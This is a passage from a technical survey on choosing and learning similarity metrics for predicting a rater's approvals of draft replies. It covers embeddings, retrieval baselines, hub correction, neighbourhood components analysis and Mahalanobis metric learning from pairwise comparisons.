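| BGE-large | 59.2 | 6.3 |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8 | 8.2 |

Even the natural results are modest. Sentence-T5-XL was the best of 25 untuned models, and OpenAI's larger embedding model averaged 62.9 per cent, with exactly 50 per cent on Canadian electoral reform. Small gaps between models mean little because the averages weight every dataset equally and four have fewer than 20 participants. The drops on hard triplets are far too large to dismiss for that reason.

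Blair and colleagues conclude that the apparent preference signal in natural data comes almost entirely from nuisance. The hard triplets alone don't establish that. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) studied software that uses a cosine threshold to decide whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. Frias measured the probability that a faithful rewrite scores higher than a reversal, which would be 0.5 by chance. When the reversals shared most of their words with the original and the faithful rewrites shared few, as in the hard triplets, this probability was exactly zero in 13 of 18 tests. When both kinds shared equally many words, it was between 0.79 and 0.90 for the two strongest of nine set-ups.

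One of those two used a BGE model, from the same family as the model that scored 6.3 per cent on hard triplets. Such a model does register reversals, but a large difference in wording outweighs them. Frias had only ten pairs of each type, so the exact figures are uncertain. Hard triplets set the nuisance part against the preference part. They show that the nuisance part can overwhelm the preference part, but not how much each contributes to ordinary comparisons. Blair and colleagues' own remedies, a projection fitted to votes and a retuned encoder, also suggest that the untuned embedding contains some preference signal. Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) have since adopted the retuned encoder in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*.

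For draft replies, the hard triplets may be more like normal use than they seem. Drafts written for the same request share a topic and much of their wording, and the rater may reject one because of a single false claim or a missing "not".

### What the test leaves open

The anchor in every triplet is the participant's own text, which states their view directly, whereas nearest-neighbour prediction starts from past choices. Somebody else usually wrote the text in a past case, and the rater may have approved it for a reason that has little to do with most of its content. Past cases also include rejections, and the method should predict that a new draft close to a rejected one will fail. No triplet uses a rejected text as its anchor, so the triplets don't test whether embeddings work for predictions based on rejections.

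No participant voted on the hard triplets either. The researchers treated the agreeing version as preferred because they had told GPT-4o to preserve the stance, but GPT-4o may not always have done so. In the example about legality, the agreeing version keeps the point about religion but no longer says that anything should be legal. Someone who wanted the thing banned for non-religious reasons could endorse this version.

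Which directions of an embedding count as nuisance depends on the rater and the task. Wording and style may be irrelevant to whether someone agrees with a political statement, but a rater may approve a draft reply because it is short, plain or formal. An embedding tuned to ignore style would predict that rater's approvals less well than the untuned one.

### Whether a frozen embedding avoids training

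A method that uses a frozen embedding, meaning one the designer leaves unchanged, still depends on training, although part of its appeal is that it seems not to, because the program only looks up cases. Developers trained the embedding without the rater's involvement, on other people's data and for purposes such as search. That training determined which differences between texts produce a large distance.

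People don't share a single notion of similarity that a model could learn. In *The Critical Role of Aspects in Measuring Document Similarity*, Hossain, Hazra and colleagues (2026) had two people rate how similar pairs of documents were. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.50 for overall similarity and 0.91 for similarity in a named aspect. Both annotators were co-authors of the paper, so strangers might agree less, but the gap is large. Comparing two embeddings gives a single score that isn't tied to a named aspect.

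A rater can check an embedding's distances by arranging a dozen past cases on a flat canvas, putting those that seem comparable close together, and comparing the layout with the distances. *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* (2026) compares embeddings with experts' arrangements of concepts in this way, and calls the mismatch a "construct gap".

The best defence of frozen embeddings is that nobody fitted them to the rater's labels, so deleting a stored case is enough to remove its influence. The distances also can't overfit a few dozen choices, so a leave-one-out test, which predicts each past case from all the others, gives a fair estimate of the error. This holds only if the designer picks the embedding without looking at the rater's past choices. Trying 25 models and keeping the one that best predicts those choices is a mild form of fitting. This defence doesn't answer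 the complaint about relevance, because a metric that is independent of the rater's labels can still compare cases in ways the rater would reject.

### Telling the model what counts as similar

Some newer embedding models let the rater or designer write an instruction defining what should count as similar. Qwen3 Embedding places the instruction in front of the query and leaves the documents unchanged. A nearest-neighbour program would therefore add the instruction to the new draft but not to the stored cases, so the distance between two drafts could depend on which one is new.

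Instructions work well for some criteria. Luo and Chatziafratis (2026), in *Lend Me Your Eyes*, tested whether a customer's message was closer to one that shared its emotion or one that shared its intent. On their scale, a model that ignores the question scores 100 and one that always follows it scores 200. Qwen3-Embedding scored 190. Models that take no instructions scored 100, but Luo and Chatziafratis raised five of them to between 125 and 158 without training. They had a language model process the text and the question, recorded which words it attended to, and gave those words more weight in the embedding. *Don't Reinvent the Wheel* (2025) instead transforms a finished generic embedding to suit the instruction.

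Stance has proved harder to capture. Blair and colleagues told two instruction-following models to find statements that "share the same stance and underlying values", which made almost no difference on natural triplets. One model scored 53.8 per cent with both this instruction and its standard one for web search, and the other scored 52.7 per cent, against 52.8 with its standard similarity instruction. Both models were fairly small, but a larger, newer one also did poorly. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) asked Qwen3-Embedding-8B for arguments that supported or attacked a claim, and 39.7 per cent of what it retrieved was on the right topic but the wrong side. Adding a second model that reads the query and each argument together reduced this only to 38.5 per cent. Further training on examples cut it to 2 per cent, but on another dataset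 the trained model retrieved more than twice as many arguments with the right stance but the wrong topic.

A possible explanation is that Luo and Chatziafratis's method gives more weight to certain words, which helps when those words contain the answer. When they grouped news articles by country, four of five models gained two to six times more on articles that named the country than on articles that only implied it. Stance, however, often depends on how the words fit together.

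Instructions can also have effects unrelated to their meaning. In *Your Prompt Should Do More*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) tried about 50 instructions on eight models, including a string of random keystrokes. Relevant instructions tended to score higher, but irrelevant ones were among the best for every model, and for one strong model so were the keystrokes. The researchers suspect that ordinary training rarely penalises a model for retrieving a near copy of the query instead of a result that fits the instruction. Training on such copies helped substantially. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) points out that models are also sensitive to how a relevant instruction is phrased. A designer who writes an instruction should therefore try several wordings, including a nonsense one, and check whether the nearest cases change sensibly.

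Another option is to apply the criterion before computing the embedding. Hossain and colleagues had a language model extract the passages about a named aspect from two documents, then compared the extracts with an ordinary embedding. When a 70-billion-parameter model did the extraction, the scores had a correlation of about 0.59 with the reference labels, and the choice among nine embedding models made little difference. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the correlation was about 0.11. GPT-4o produced the labels, though human annotators agreed closely with it on a sample. For draft replies, the extracts might be each draft's factual claims or its attempts at humour. Someone still has to name the aspect, and, as with hand-chosen features, anything left out of the extracts cannot affect the distance.

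## Checking which past choices the metric retrieves

Accuracy figures can make a useless metric look good. Suppose the rater approves 80 per cent of drafts, and a program predicts each new judgment by majority vote of five past cases drawn at random. The program will be right about 77 per cent of the time, because most random draws contain mostly approvals. Anyone who read those cases would spot the problem at once. Reading the cases also works when the store holds only a few dozen, too few to measure accuracy precisely.

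### Comparing two metrics' lists

A sensible start is to list the top k precedents for about twenty new cases, including some awkward ones, with each precedent's distance, judgment and date. Comparing the lists from two metrics shows where the choice of metric matters. In the earlier example with six drafts, the three nearest drafts were B, A and C by raw distance, and E, F and B by scaled distance.

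Jaccard similarity measures how far two lists X and Y overlap:

J(X, Y) = (number of cases in both lists) / (number of cases in at least one)

Only B is in both lists, and five different cases appear in at least one, so J is 1/5, or 0.2. Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. Two lists of ten that share five cases score only 5/15, or 0.33, even though half of each list matches.

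The score also has to be compared with chance. Two random lists of k cases from a store of n share k²/n cases on average. For lists of three from a store of six, the average is 1.5, so the lists from the raw and scaled metrics overlap less than two random lists typically would. In a store of 1,000 cases, random lists of ten would share an average of 0.1 cases, and even two shared cases would suggest that the metrics have something in common.

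Commercial systems that look up facts about a person can retrieve almost entirely different facts for the same question. In *Beyond Recall*, Gulaya (2026) gave five such systems the same facts from the first halves of 14 historical autobiographies. The systems then retrieved facts for 546 questions about how the authors behaved in the second halves. In 35.9 per cent of the 5,460 pairwise comparisons, the two systems' top-ten lists had no facts in common. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.083, and it rose only to 0.191 when sharing a theme was enough for two facts to count as a match.

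Gulaya has an interest in the result. He gives an email address at Base Layer, whose own retrieval method was one of the five, and the paper's main purpose is to test a profile document that Base Layer's software writes. Evidence that other companies' systems disagree helps the case for such a document. But including Base Layer didn't create the disagreement, since the share of comparisons with no common fact rises to 40.4 per cent without it. Part of the disagreement arises because one system, Letta, often returned duplicates, so its top ten held only about 3.5 distinct facts on average. Even if all of those were in another system's list of ten, the Jaccard similarity would be only about 0.35.

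If two metrics retrieve lists with little overlap, you can't tell from that alone which list is better or whether the predictions would differ. When the rater has rejected ten drafts for the same fault, the metrics can pick different rejections that are equally relevant. Lists that overlap heavily may still be poor, because two embedding models trained on similar data may retrieve the same irrelevant cases.

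### Asking the rater

The rater can judge which of the retrieved cases are relevant to the new decision. To compare the metrics fairly, the designer should pool the cases each metric retrieved, add a few random ones, shuffle them, and hide which metric picked each case. The random cases show how often the rater marks a case as relevant when no metric selected it. Hiding the old judgments also helps, because a rater who has already decided to reject the new draft may otherwise accept only past rejections as comparable.

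The question put to the rater should name the decision. Hossain and colleagues found that people agree much less about overall similarity than about similarity in a named respect, so "Does your judgment of this old draft bear on how you would judge the new one?" is better than "Are these drafts similar?" Suppose the rater reviews five precedents from each metric for each of twenty new drafts, and accepts 62 of the 100 from one metric, 35 of the 100 from another and 20 per cent of the random cases. Each percentage has a standard error of about five points, or somewhat more if some new drafts have few good precedents under any metric. The 27-point gap between the two metrics would still be hard to explain by chance.

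The answers also help to set k, because they show how far down the lists the relevant cases go. Extra cases can make results worse. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is Personal*, gave language models records of a user's past behaviour to help with tasks such as rating products and writing headlines. Results were best with five records. With ten, the records made the result worse than using none 31.7 per cent of the time, up from 23.2 per cent.

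A past choice may be relevant to a new case without reflecting anything particular to the rater. When Liu and colleagues replaced users' records with closely matched ones from other people, a combined quality score fell only from 100 to 99.1. Many of the records had apparently helped as general examples of the task. A designer with access to several raters' stored judgments could run a similar test by predicting one rater's choices from other people's judgments of equally similar cases. If the predictions hardly change, the metric is mostly retrieving cases on which people agree. The predictions may still be accurate, but they are not evidence that the program has captured this rater's taste.

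Raters can be wrong about their own reasons, so a precedent they dismiss may still predict well. Their objections are most useful when they explain why, as in "that one was a complaint and this is an apology", because the explanation may point to a feature missing from the metric.

### Relevant cases that look unrelated

Reviewing the lists reveals bad precedents that the metric retrieved, but not good ones that it missed. Suppose a rater once rejected a wine recommendation for religious reasons, and a new draft recommends nachos with pork. The old rejection may be the best precedent in the store, but the metric could miss it because the two drafts share hardly any words and no obvious topic.

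*LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tests for this problem with 1,936 requests to an AI assistant, such as asking for a workout routine. The right answer depends on something about the user, such as age, religion, location or health, that past conversations reveal only indirectly. For each request, the researchers took conversations that revealed the relevant fact and kept the one least similar to the request, or the five least similar when the fact had to be pieced together. They then surrounded these with the most similar conversations from a pool of about 700 that revealed nothing about the user. The longest histories contain 500 conversations.

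To show how this differs from earlier tests, Okite and colleagues define a score called Proximity Advantage:

PA = share of requests for which c̄ > cos(request, random irrelevant conversation)

Here c̄ is the average cosine similarity between the request and its relevant conversations, measured with a small general-purpose embedding model. A score of 50 per cent means relevant conversations are no closer to the request than random irrelevant ones. Three older tests, PrefEval, LongMemEval and PersonaMem, scored 98.7, 97.8 and 91.2 per cent, so a system could do well on them by similarity alone. A fourth, ImplexConv, scored 61.1 per cent. LUCid scored 51.2 per cent. Its hard subset, the 895 requests that depend on age, location or religion, scored 22.1 per cent, which means irrelevant conversations were usually closer to those requests than relevant ones.

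A designer can compute the same score for a rater's store once the rater has marked some relevant precedents. A metric with a high score can still miss relevant cases, because the score compares a relevant case with only one other at a time. With a score of 91 per cent and 200 irrelevant cases in the store, an average of about 18 irrelevant cases would be closer to the new item than the relevant one, so the relevant case could easily fall outside the top ten.

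Okite and colleagues tested retrieval on histories of 200 conversations. Contriever, an embedding model trained for search, ranked a relevant conversation in the top ten for 34 per cent of all requests. On the hard subset, it ranked one in the top five for only 0.67 per cent of requests, or six out of 895. Each hard request has one relevant conversation, so choosing five at random would have found it more often, about 2.5 per cent of the time. The best of six embedding models ranked the relevant conversation in the top ten for 5.8 per cent of hard requests, compared with about 5 per cent for random choice.

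The researchers also asked language models to reorder 30 conversations, one of which was the relevant one. On hard requests, Qwen-3.5-27B put the relevant conversation in the top ten 13 per cent of the time. This rose to 35 per cent when they told the model to look for information that would change the answer, even on an unrelated topic. A random order would give 33 per cent, so the instruction seems to have removed a harmful bias towards similar topics without helping the model much to identify the relevant conversation.

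These failure rates do not measure how often a real rater's best precedents look unrelated, because Okite and colleagues deliberately paired dissimilar relevant conversations with similar irrelevant ones. They describe the test as diagnostic, not as a complete measure of real-world performance. The users are also fictional, and the conversations contain facts about them, not judgments that a nearest-neighbour program could copy. LUCid does establish that every embedding model tested can fail to retrieve a relevant case. The easiest way to look for such cases in a rater's store is to ask the rather, for each new item, whether they remember an earlier decision that should have been retrieved.

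### Word matching, embeddings and recency

Any metric should beat simple alternatives such as BM25 and recency. BM25 is a standard search formula that scores a text by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight and adjusting for length. Recency means retrieving the latest cases regardless of their content.

Two studies compared these methods with embeddings and random choice on personal histories. *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization* (Qiu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) had a language model read some of a user's past reviews, then write product reviews in that user's style. *PrLM* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) did the same for news headlines, titles of scholarly papers and paraphrased tweets. The scores below are ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the output shares with what the user actually wrote, on a scale of 0 to 100.

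| Task | Study | Random | Recency | BM25 | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | Qiu and colleagues | 32.9 | 34.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Film and TV reviews | Qiu and colleagues | 29.6 | 29.8 | 29.5 | 29.6 |
| Music reviews | Qiu and colleagues | 30.6 | 30.9 | 30.7 | 30.8 |
| News headlines | Zhang and colleagues | 8.2 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 9.7 |
| Scholarly titles | Zhang and colleagues | 26.1 | 28.7 | 31.1 | 30.2 |
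| Tweets | Zhang and colleagues | 30.9 | 30.4 | 31.0 | 32.5 |

Recency scored best on all three kinds of review, BM25 on scholarly titles, and the embedding on headlines and tweets, though some of the gaps are tiny. For film and TV reviews, the model scored 26.1 without any past reviews, and adding random ones gave about nine-tenths of the gain from adding recent ones. A person's writing style probably shows in almost any review they have written, so these tasks are weak evidence about predicting a rater's judgments, which may depend on finding the right past case.

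Three of the tasks in *Less Is Personal* come closer to predicting judgments: identifying which paper an author cited, tagging films and predicting star ratings. BM25 and Contriever performed almost equally on all three. They scored 63.1 and 64.5 per cent on citations and 50.2 and 49.8 per cent on film tags, and their average errors on ratings were 0.317 and 0.314 stars. On scholarly titles Contriever was slightly ahead of BM25, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found BM25 ahead of a different embedding model. Because the results are so close and the ranking varies between studies, BM25 is worth testing on the rater's own store before adopting anything more elaborate.

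Recency works when the latest cases are a better guide than older ones that look more similar. That can happen because the rater's preferences have changed, or because the new item continues what came just before it. In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied ten people's real conversations with an AI companion, which lasted up to four months. They checked whether each method's top five results contained an earlier message that the reply needed. Recency succeeded 95.9 per cent of the time and BM25 23.6 per cent, but most replies needed only the current thread. When the needed message was far back, recency succeeded 2.2 per cent of the time and BM25 24.8 per cent. Recency scored well overall mainly because people rarely referred to the distant past, doing so in only 3.4 per cent of messages in a random sample.

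The same thing could happen with draft replies if the rater judges several drafts for one request in a row. A recency metric would then retrieve the other drafts for that request and appear very accurate. Excluding cases from the same request shows whether recent judgments still predict better.

Recency doesn't have to be all or nothing. The soft rule can multiply each case's weight by 2^(−age/h), where h is the half-life, the time after which a judgment counts half as much:

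wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ²) · 2^(−ageᵢ/h) = exp(−(dᵢ² + 0.69 · ageᵢ/h))

Age then acts like one more difference between the cases. With a half-life of 90 days, a judgment from a year ago has 6 per cent of the weight of an equally similar one from today. This suits a rater who has gradually come to like jokes less. It works badly for a firm objection that seldom comes up, such as one to dangerous medical advice, because a year-old rejection will have little weight when a similar case appears.

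The designer may be able to tell from the record whether preferences have changed by finding pairs of very similar cases with opposite judgments and putting each pair in date order. If the rater approved the earlier one and rejected the later one in nearly every pair, older cases should probably get less weight. If the reversals go both ways, the cause is more likely inconsistency or a missing feature.

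### Hubs and cases that never appear

Some stored cases, called hubs, appear in many top-k lists whatever the new item is. To find them, the designer uses each stored case as a query against the rest and counts how many top-k lists each case appears in. The average count is always k, but individual counts can vary enormously. *NeighborRetr* (2025) uses the term "antihubs" for items that appear in almost no lists.

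*HypRAG* (2026) reports a severe example from text search. With one embedding method, 97.45 per cent of 100,000 passages never appeared in the top ten for any of 6,980 queries. Some passages had to be left out, because the top-ten lists had only 69,800 places in total, but just 2,550 passages filled all of them, appearing an average of about 27 times each. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) notes that hubs occur in many kinds of data and have made nearest-neighbour recommendation worse.

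Hubs tend to lie near the centre of the data. In the earlier example of fifty irrelevant features, each with a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance between two random cases averages 100. The squared distance between a new item and a case that is exactly average on all fifty features averages only 50. Few cases are that central, but any case nearer the centre than most is also closer to new items on average. A middling draft can therefore be retrieved as a precedent for nearly every new item, even if it isn't much like any of them.

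In a rater's store, a hub gives one judgment too much influence. Suppose there are 40 cases and k is 5. A case that appears in 25 of the 40 lists, five times the average, influences more than half of the predictions. If the rater misjudged that draft because they were tired or misread it, the mistake affects all of those predictions. An antihub has the opposite problem: it never appears in a list, so the rater's judgment of it is unused. Probably the quickest useful way to review a metric is to show the rater the five most frequent precedents and the cases that never appear. Sometimes a hub turns out to be a fair precedent because it is typical of what the rater sees.

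If it isn't, the designer can penalise cases that are close to everything. *MINER* (2026), a study of image search, uses a correction called CSLS:

adjusted(q, i) = 2s(q, i) − r(q) − r(i)

Here s(q, i) is the ordinary similarity between a new item q and a stored case i, r(q) is the average similarity of q to its k nearest cases, and r(i) is the average similarity of i to its k nearest queries. With a single rater, the other stored cases can serve as those queries. Since r(q) is the same for every stored case, it doesn't affect the ranking and can be dropped, which leaves 2s(q, i) − r(i). Suppose a hub has a similarity of 0.80 to q and an r(i) of 0.78, while another case has a similarity of 0.74 and an r(i) of 0.60. The hub scores 1.60 − 0.78 = 0.82 and the other case scores 1.48 − 0.60 = 0.88, so the other case ranks above the hub despite its lower similarity.

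The correction makes the similarity of two cases depend on the other cases in the store. If the rater withdraws a judgment, the program must recompute r(i) for every case that had the deleted case among its nearest neighbours. Otherwise, the deleted case will still affect which precedents come first.

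## Learning the metric from choices

A program can choose a metric by testing several on the rater's past judgments and keeping the one that predicts them best. For the six drafts in the earlier example, it is enough to use a leave-one-out test, which predicts the rater's judgment of each draft from the judgments of the other five.

With k = 3, the program gets all six drafts right when unsupported claims are the only feature, but only three when length is the only feature. The rejected drafts all have about 300 words, and the approved drafts are either longer or shorter. Each approved draft therefore has at least two rejected drafts among its three nearest neighbours, and the program wrongly predicts rejection. It also gets only three right using both features, each divided by its standard deviation, even though that metric predicted approval for the new draft.

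The program therefore compares drafts by their unsupported claims and ignores length. For the new draft, with 300 words and no unsupported claims, the precedents become D, E and F, and the vote is three to none for approval. Six drafts are far too few to show that this rater never cares about length. The same procedure works on longer records and with richer metrics, but richer metrics take more choices to learn, and one rater makes a limited number.

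### One weight per feature

A feature can also be given partial weight. The number of leave-one-out errors is a poor guide to such weights because it changes in jumps. Suppose the program starts from the scaled metric and gradually raises the weight on unsupported claims. The count doesn't change until the weight reaches 1.6 times its original value, when the prediction for D becomes right. The prediction for E becomes right at 1.9 times and the one for F at 2.4 times. After that the count stays at six, however large the weight becomes. Wherever the count stays constant, it doesn't show whether a small change in the weight is an improvement.

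Goldberger, Roweis and colleagues, in *Neighbourhood Components Analysis*, replace the count with a score that changes smoothly. In their method, known as NCA, each case i copies the judgment of one other case, picked at random, and nearer cases have a better chance. The probability of picking case j is

pᵢⱼ = exp(−dᵢⱼ²) / Σ exp(−dᵢₘ²)

where the sum covers every case m except i itself. The probability that case i ends up with the right judgment is

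pᵢ = Σ pᵢⱼ, over the cases j that have the same judgment as i

Here pᵢ is the share of the soft nearest-neighbour vote that goes to the right answer. The sum of pᵢ over all cases is the expected number of correct predictions, and training adjusts the weights to maximise this sum.

For draft F under the scaled metric, the other approved drafts, D and E, get weights of 0.543 and 0.001, and the rejected drafts A, B and C get 0.023, 0.057 and 0.004. The probability of predicting F correctly is therefore 0.544/0.628, or 0.87. The table gives the total for four metrics, whose weights multiply the squared differences after scaling.

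| Weight on length | Weight on claims | Leave-one-out, k = 3 | NCA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 of 6 | 3.78 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 of 6 | 4.82 |
| 0 | 1 | 6 of 6 | 5.24 |
| 0 | 4 | 6 of 6 | 5.94 |

The NCA score improves when claims are added to length, but the error count does not. With length removed, the score keeps rising towards 6 as the weight on claims grows, so training would keep increasing that weight indefinitely. A very large weight makes each prediction depend only on the nearest drafts and gives every predicted answer a probability close to 1. Six drafts are too few to justify that confidence. The usual remedies are to subtract a penalty for large weights from the score or to stop training early.

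Oneaţă (2011) points out in *Fast low-rank metric learning* that NCA compares every case with every other, so its computing time grows with the square of the number of cases. This is a problem for large datasets but not for one rater, because 300 cases make only 44,850 pairs.

A program can also track how uncertain the weights are. In *Learning Solution Similarity in Preference-based CBR*, Abdel-Aziz, Strickert and Hüllermeier assign a probability to each possible set of weights and update these probabilities after every choice. They assume that people usually prefer the option closer to their ideal, and they model choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, where each option's score is the negative of its weighted distance from the ideal.

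Suppose a rater chooses between a draft that is two standard deviations from the ideal length and a draft that is one standard deviation from the ideal number of unsupported claims. The program considers two sets of weights equally likely: 0.2 for length and 0.8 for claims, or the reverse. The rater has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the draft with the wrong length under the first set and a 20 per cent chance under the second. If the rater chooses that draft, the probability of the first set rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

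In simulations with two features, the estimate was still fairly wide after 50 choices but much narrower by 500. When Abdel-Aziz and colleagues gave the program a slightly wrong ideal, the weights became more equal, because the errors made both features look equally informative. They then simulated wine customers who cared about three chemical properties to different degrees. Learned weights led to better recommendations than equal weights, especially when each customer could answer only a few questions, though real customers may choose less consistently than the simulated ones.

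### Learning from corrections

Besides the choices themselves, a program can learn from a rater's comparisons of the precedents. A rater who says that F is a better comparison than E gives direct evidence about the metric. In *Optimizing Similarity Assessment in Case-Based Reasoning*, Stahl and Gabel ask a user to rank retrieved cases by usefulness. The program measures how far this ranking differs from its own, then looks for a similarity function that reduces the difference. Reordering a list of five cases gives the order of ten pairs, so corrections can supply training data faster than new judgments do.

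Some corrections show that the metric has the wrong form. In the running example, E is 150 words shorter than the new draft and F is 150 words longer, and F also contains an unsupported claim, so any pair of weights puts E at least as close as F. If a rater ranks F first, perhaps because a very short reply omits too much, no weights can reproduce that ranking. A local similarity function that falls faster for shorter drafts than for longer ones could reproduce it.

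Stahl and Gabel learn such functions with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters and combines candidate functions and discards the worst. Learning similarity functions gives the program far more freedom than learning weights, because an attribute with a single weight may need a whole table of similarities. On six standard prediction datasets, functions learned from 25 examples produced 96 per cent as many errors as an ordinary distance, which is almost no improvement. Functions learned from 200 examples produced about 58 per cent as many.

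Background knowledge made up for much of the missing data. Stahl and Gabel ruled out implausible functions, such as those in which a value isn't fully similar to itself, and let an expert specify parts of the function in advance. With 25 examples, this cut errors to 71 per cent of those made with the ordinary distance. They report that learning weights alone is much less prone to overfitting, so a rater with a few dozen cases should probably start by learning only the weights and set the local functions by hand.

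### A matrix of weights

A metric with only one weight per feature can't express how features combine. Suppose a rater likes long replies if they cite enough sources and short ones if they cite few. The rater's preference depends on whether a reply's length suits its number of sources, which neither feature shows by itself.

A Mahalanobis distance can capture this. It replaces the list of weights with a matrix M:

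d(x, x′)² = (x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′)

For two features that differ by Δ₁ and Δ₂, this works out as

d² = M₁₁Δ₁² + 2M₁₂Δ₁Δ₂ + M₂₂Δ₂²

The entries M₁₁ and M₂₂ are ordinary feature weights, and M₁₂ determines how differences in the two features interact. The matrix must be positive semidefinite so that d² is never negative. Suppose the features are length in hundreds of words and number of sources, with M₁₁ = M₂₂ = 1 and M₁₂ = −0.9. The squared distance between two drafts is then 0.2 if one has 100 more words and one more source than the other, but 3.8 if it has 100 more words and one fewer source.

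*Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons* (Xu and Davenport, 2020) explains how to read a larger matrix. Its eigenvectors are the combinations of features that matter, and its eigenvalues are their weights. In the example, the combination "more words and more sources" has weight 0.1, and "more words and fewer sources" has weight 1.9.

Any such matrix can be written as M = LLᵀ, and the distance is then ordinary Euclidean distance after replacing each description x with Lᵀx. If L has r columns, Lᵀx has r numbers. This low-rank projection keeps only r combinations of the features.

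A matrix still can't represent every pattern of similarity. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's driving example, the two illegal combinations of city and side of the road resemble each other, and so do the two legal ones. If we code each city and each side as +1 or −1, the matrix with M₁₁ = M₂₂ = 1 and M₁₂ = −1 puts the two legal combinations at distance zero, but it puts the two illegal ones farther apart than any other pair. The only matrix that puts both pairs at distance zero puts everything at distance zero. A neural encoder doesn't have this limit, because it computes new features from the text before comparing anything.

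### How many choices a matrix needs

A metric with one weight per dimension has 768 weights to learn for a 768-dimensional embedding. A rank-20 projection has 20 × 768 = 15,360 entries, and a full symmetric matrix has 768 × 769/2 = 295,296 separate entries. A rater might supply a few hundred choices, each showing only which option they liked better or whether they approved. That is too little data to determine even the 768 weights without further assumptions.

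The theory of ideal-point models gives more exact requirements. Let u be the description of the rater's ideal, which the program doesn't know. The rater prefers item x to item z if x is closer to u under M, which means that the following difference is negative:

d(x, u)² − d(z, u)² = xᵀMx − zᵀMz − 2uᵀM(x − z)

The term uᵀMu appears in both distances and cancels. The formula still multiplies two unknowns, M and u. Defining v = −2Mu turns the last term into vᵀ(x − z) and makes the whole expression linear in M and v. If raters could say exactly how much closer one item was, each comparison would give one linear equation. With d features, M has d(d + 1)/2 unknown entries and v has d. The total is 20 unknowns for five features and 296,064 for 768.

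Xu and Davenport showed that a program can learn M and u together from one person's ordinary choices. They simulated users with 2, 5 and 10 features and between 10 and 500 comparisons. Errors shrank quickly with more comparisons, and in the two-feature tests the method found users' favourite items more reliably than methods that assumed Euclidean distance. When the true distance was Euclidean, learning a matrix made the results only slightly worse. With five features, estimates were poor below about 40 comparisons and very accurate above about 200. Two hundred is ten times the number of unknowns, and that ratio seems a sensible first guess at what a real rater would need.

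They also tried real decisions on doctoral applications, where missing features distorted the learned ideal applicant. That applicant had a quantitative test score of 162.5 out of 170 and a grade average of 4.06, above the maximum of 4.0. The department surely didn't prefer weaker test scores. It had rejected many applicants with high scores for reasons that the five recorded features didn't cover, and the program could fit those rejections only by moving the ideal.

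### Sharing a metric between raters

If several people perceive items in the same way and differ only in their ideals, they can share the cost of learning the matrix. Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, give all users one M and each user their own u. With K users, the average number of exact comparisons each must provide falls to

d + d(d + 1)/(2K)

For 768 dimensions, this means 296,064 comparisons for one user, or about 1,063 per user for a thousand users. In general, the number of comparisons each user needs falls from order d² to order d once there are about as many users as dimensions. Canal and colleagues prove that the same scaling holds, up to logarithmic factors, for predicting noisy choices. If M has low rank r, each user needs only on the order of r comparisons, though their proof requires a very large number of users.

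To identify a full matrix, people must also compare at least d(d + 1)/2 + d + 1 different items, where d is the number of embedding dimensions. For 768 dimensions, that is 296,065 items, more drafts than any group of raters will see. A designer who wants a full matrix should first cut the embedding to 10 or 20 dimensions, which lowers the minimum to 66 or 231 items.

Canal and colleagues tested the shared metric on 48 people who had compared every pair of 37 colours. Each colour was described by three numbers, in a system designed so that equal distances look equally different. A learned metric predicted people's choices markedly better than those distances did, and it gave most weight to lightness. A good measure of visual similarity can therefore be a poor predictor of preference. Below about 20 comparisons per person, a shared metric did slightly better than separate ones. With more data,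 the separate metrics did better, though each had only six distinct entries to learn because the colours had three dimensions.

Adding more users does not always help. Wang, So and Vinayak (2024) prove in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* that if each user makes d comparisons or fewer, where d is the number of coordinates in a user's ideal point, their answers generally reveal nothing about the shared matrix, even with infinitely many users and exact answers. For example, if d is 768 and a user makes 768 comparisons, a wrong matrix produces up to 768 errors, but adjusting the 768 unknown coordinates of that user's ideal point can cancel them all. Each new user adds at least as many unknowns as comparisons, so every matrix fits the data perfectly.

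Items that fall into groups, each varying in only a few ways, are an exception. Within a group that varies in r ways, r + 1 exact comparisons per user can be enough, with enough users and variety among the items. A program can then learn the metric for each group and combine the results. In simulations with ten dimensions and 80 groups that each varied in one way, Wang and colleagues recovered the matrix fairly well from two noisy choices per user. Recovery got worse as the items fit their groups less closely. Drafts of apologies, summaries and refusals may form such groups, but a designer would have to check.

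The impossibility result also assumes that nobody's ideal is known. If the rater has written down what they want, or an approved draft can stand in for the ideal, the 768 extra unknowns disappear. This makes the problem far easier and helps to explain how Blair and colleagues could learn useful metrics from modest amounts of data.

### A projection fitted to votes

Blair and colleagues left sentence-T5-XL unchanged and learned a rank-20 projection L for each of their 11 deliberation datasets. They scored a statement x for a participant with anchor a as

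−‖Lᵀa − Lᵀx‖²

and fitted L to the votes with the Bradley-Terry formula. Average triplet accuracy rose from 65.2 to 77.6 per cent on natural triplets. On hard triplets, in which wording and stance conflict, it rose from 48.3 to 81.1 per cent, although no hard triplet had been in the training data. In the example about legality and religion, the projection lowered the reversed version's similarity from 0.87 to −0.74 and raised the agreeing version's from 0.82 to 0.99.

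The frozen embedding must therefore have contained a good deal of information about stance that ordinary cosine similarity obscured. Accuracy rose with the rank of the projection up to 20 and then levelled off, so about 20 directions were enough for each topic.

Blair and colleagues also tried three other ways of fitting a score to the same votes.

| Score fitted to votes | Natural triplets (%) | Hard triplets (%) |
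|---|---|---|
| Distance after one projection | 77.6 | 81.1 |
| Distance after a nonlinear map | 73.5 | 66.5 |
| Separate projections for anchor and statement | 77.0 | 73.7 |
| Dot product instead of distance | 77.9 | 73.3 |

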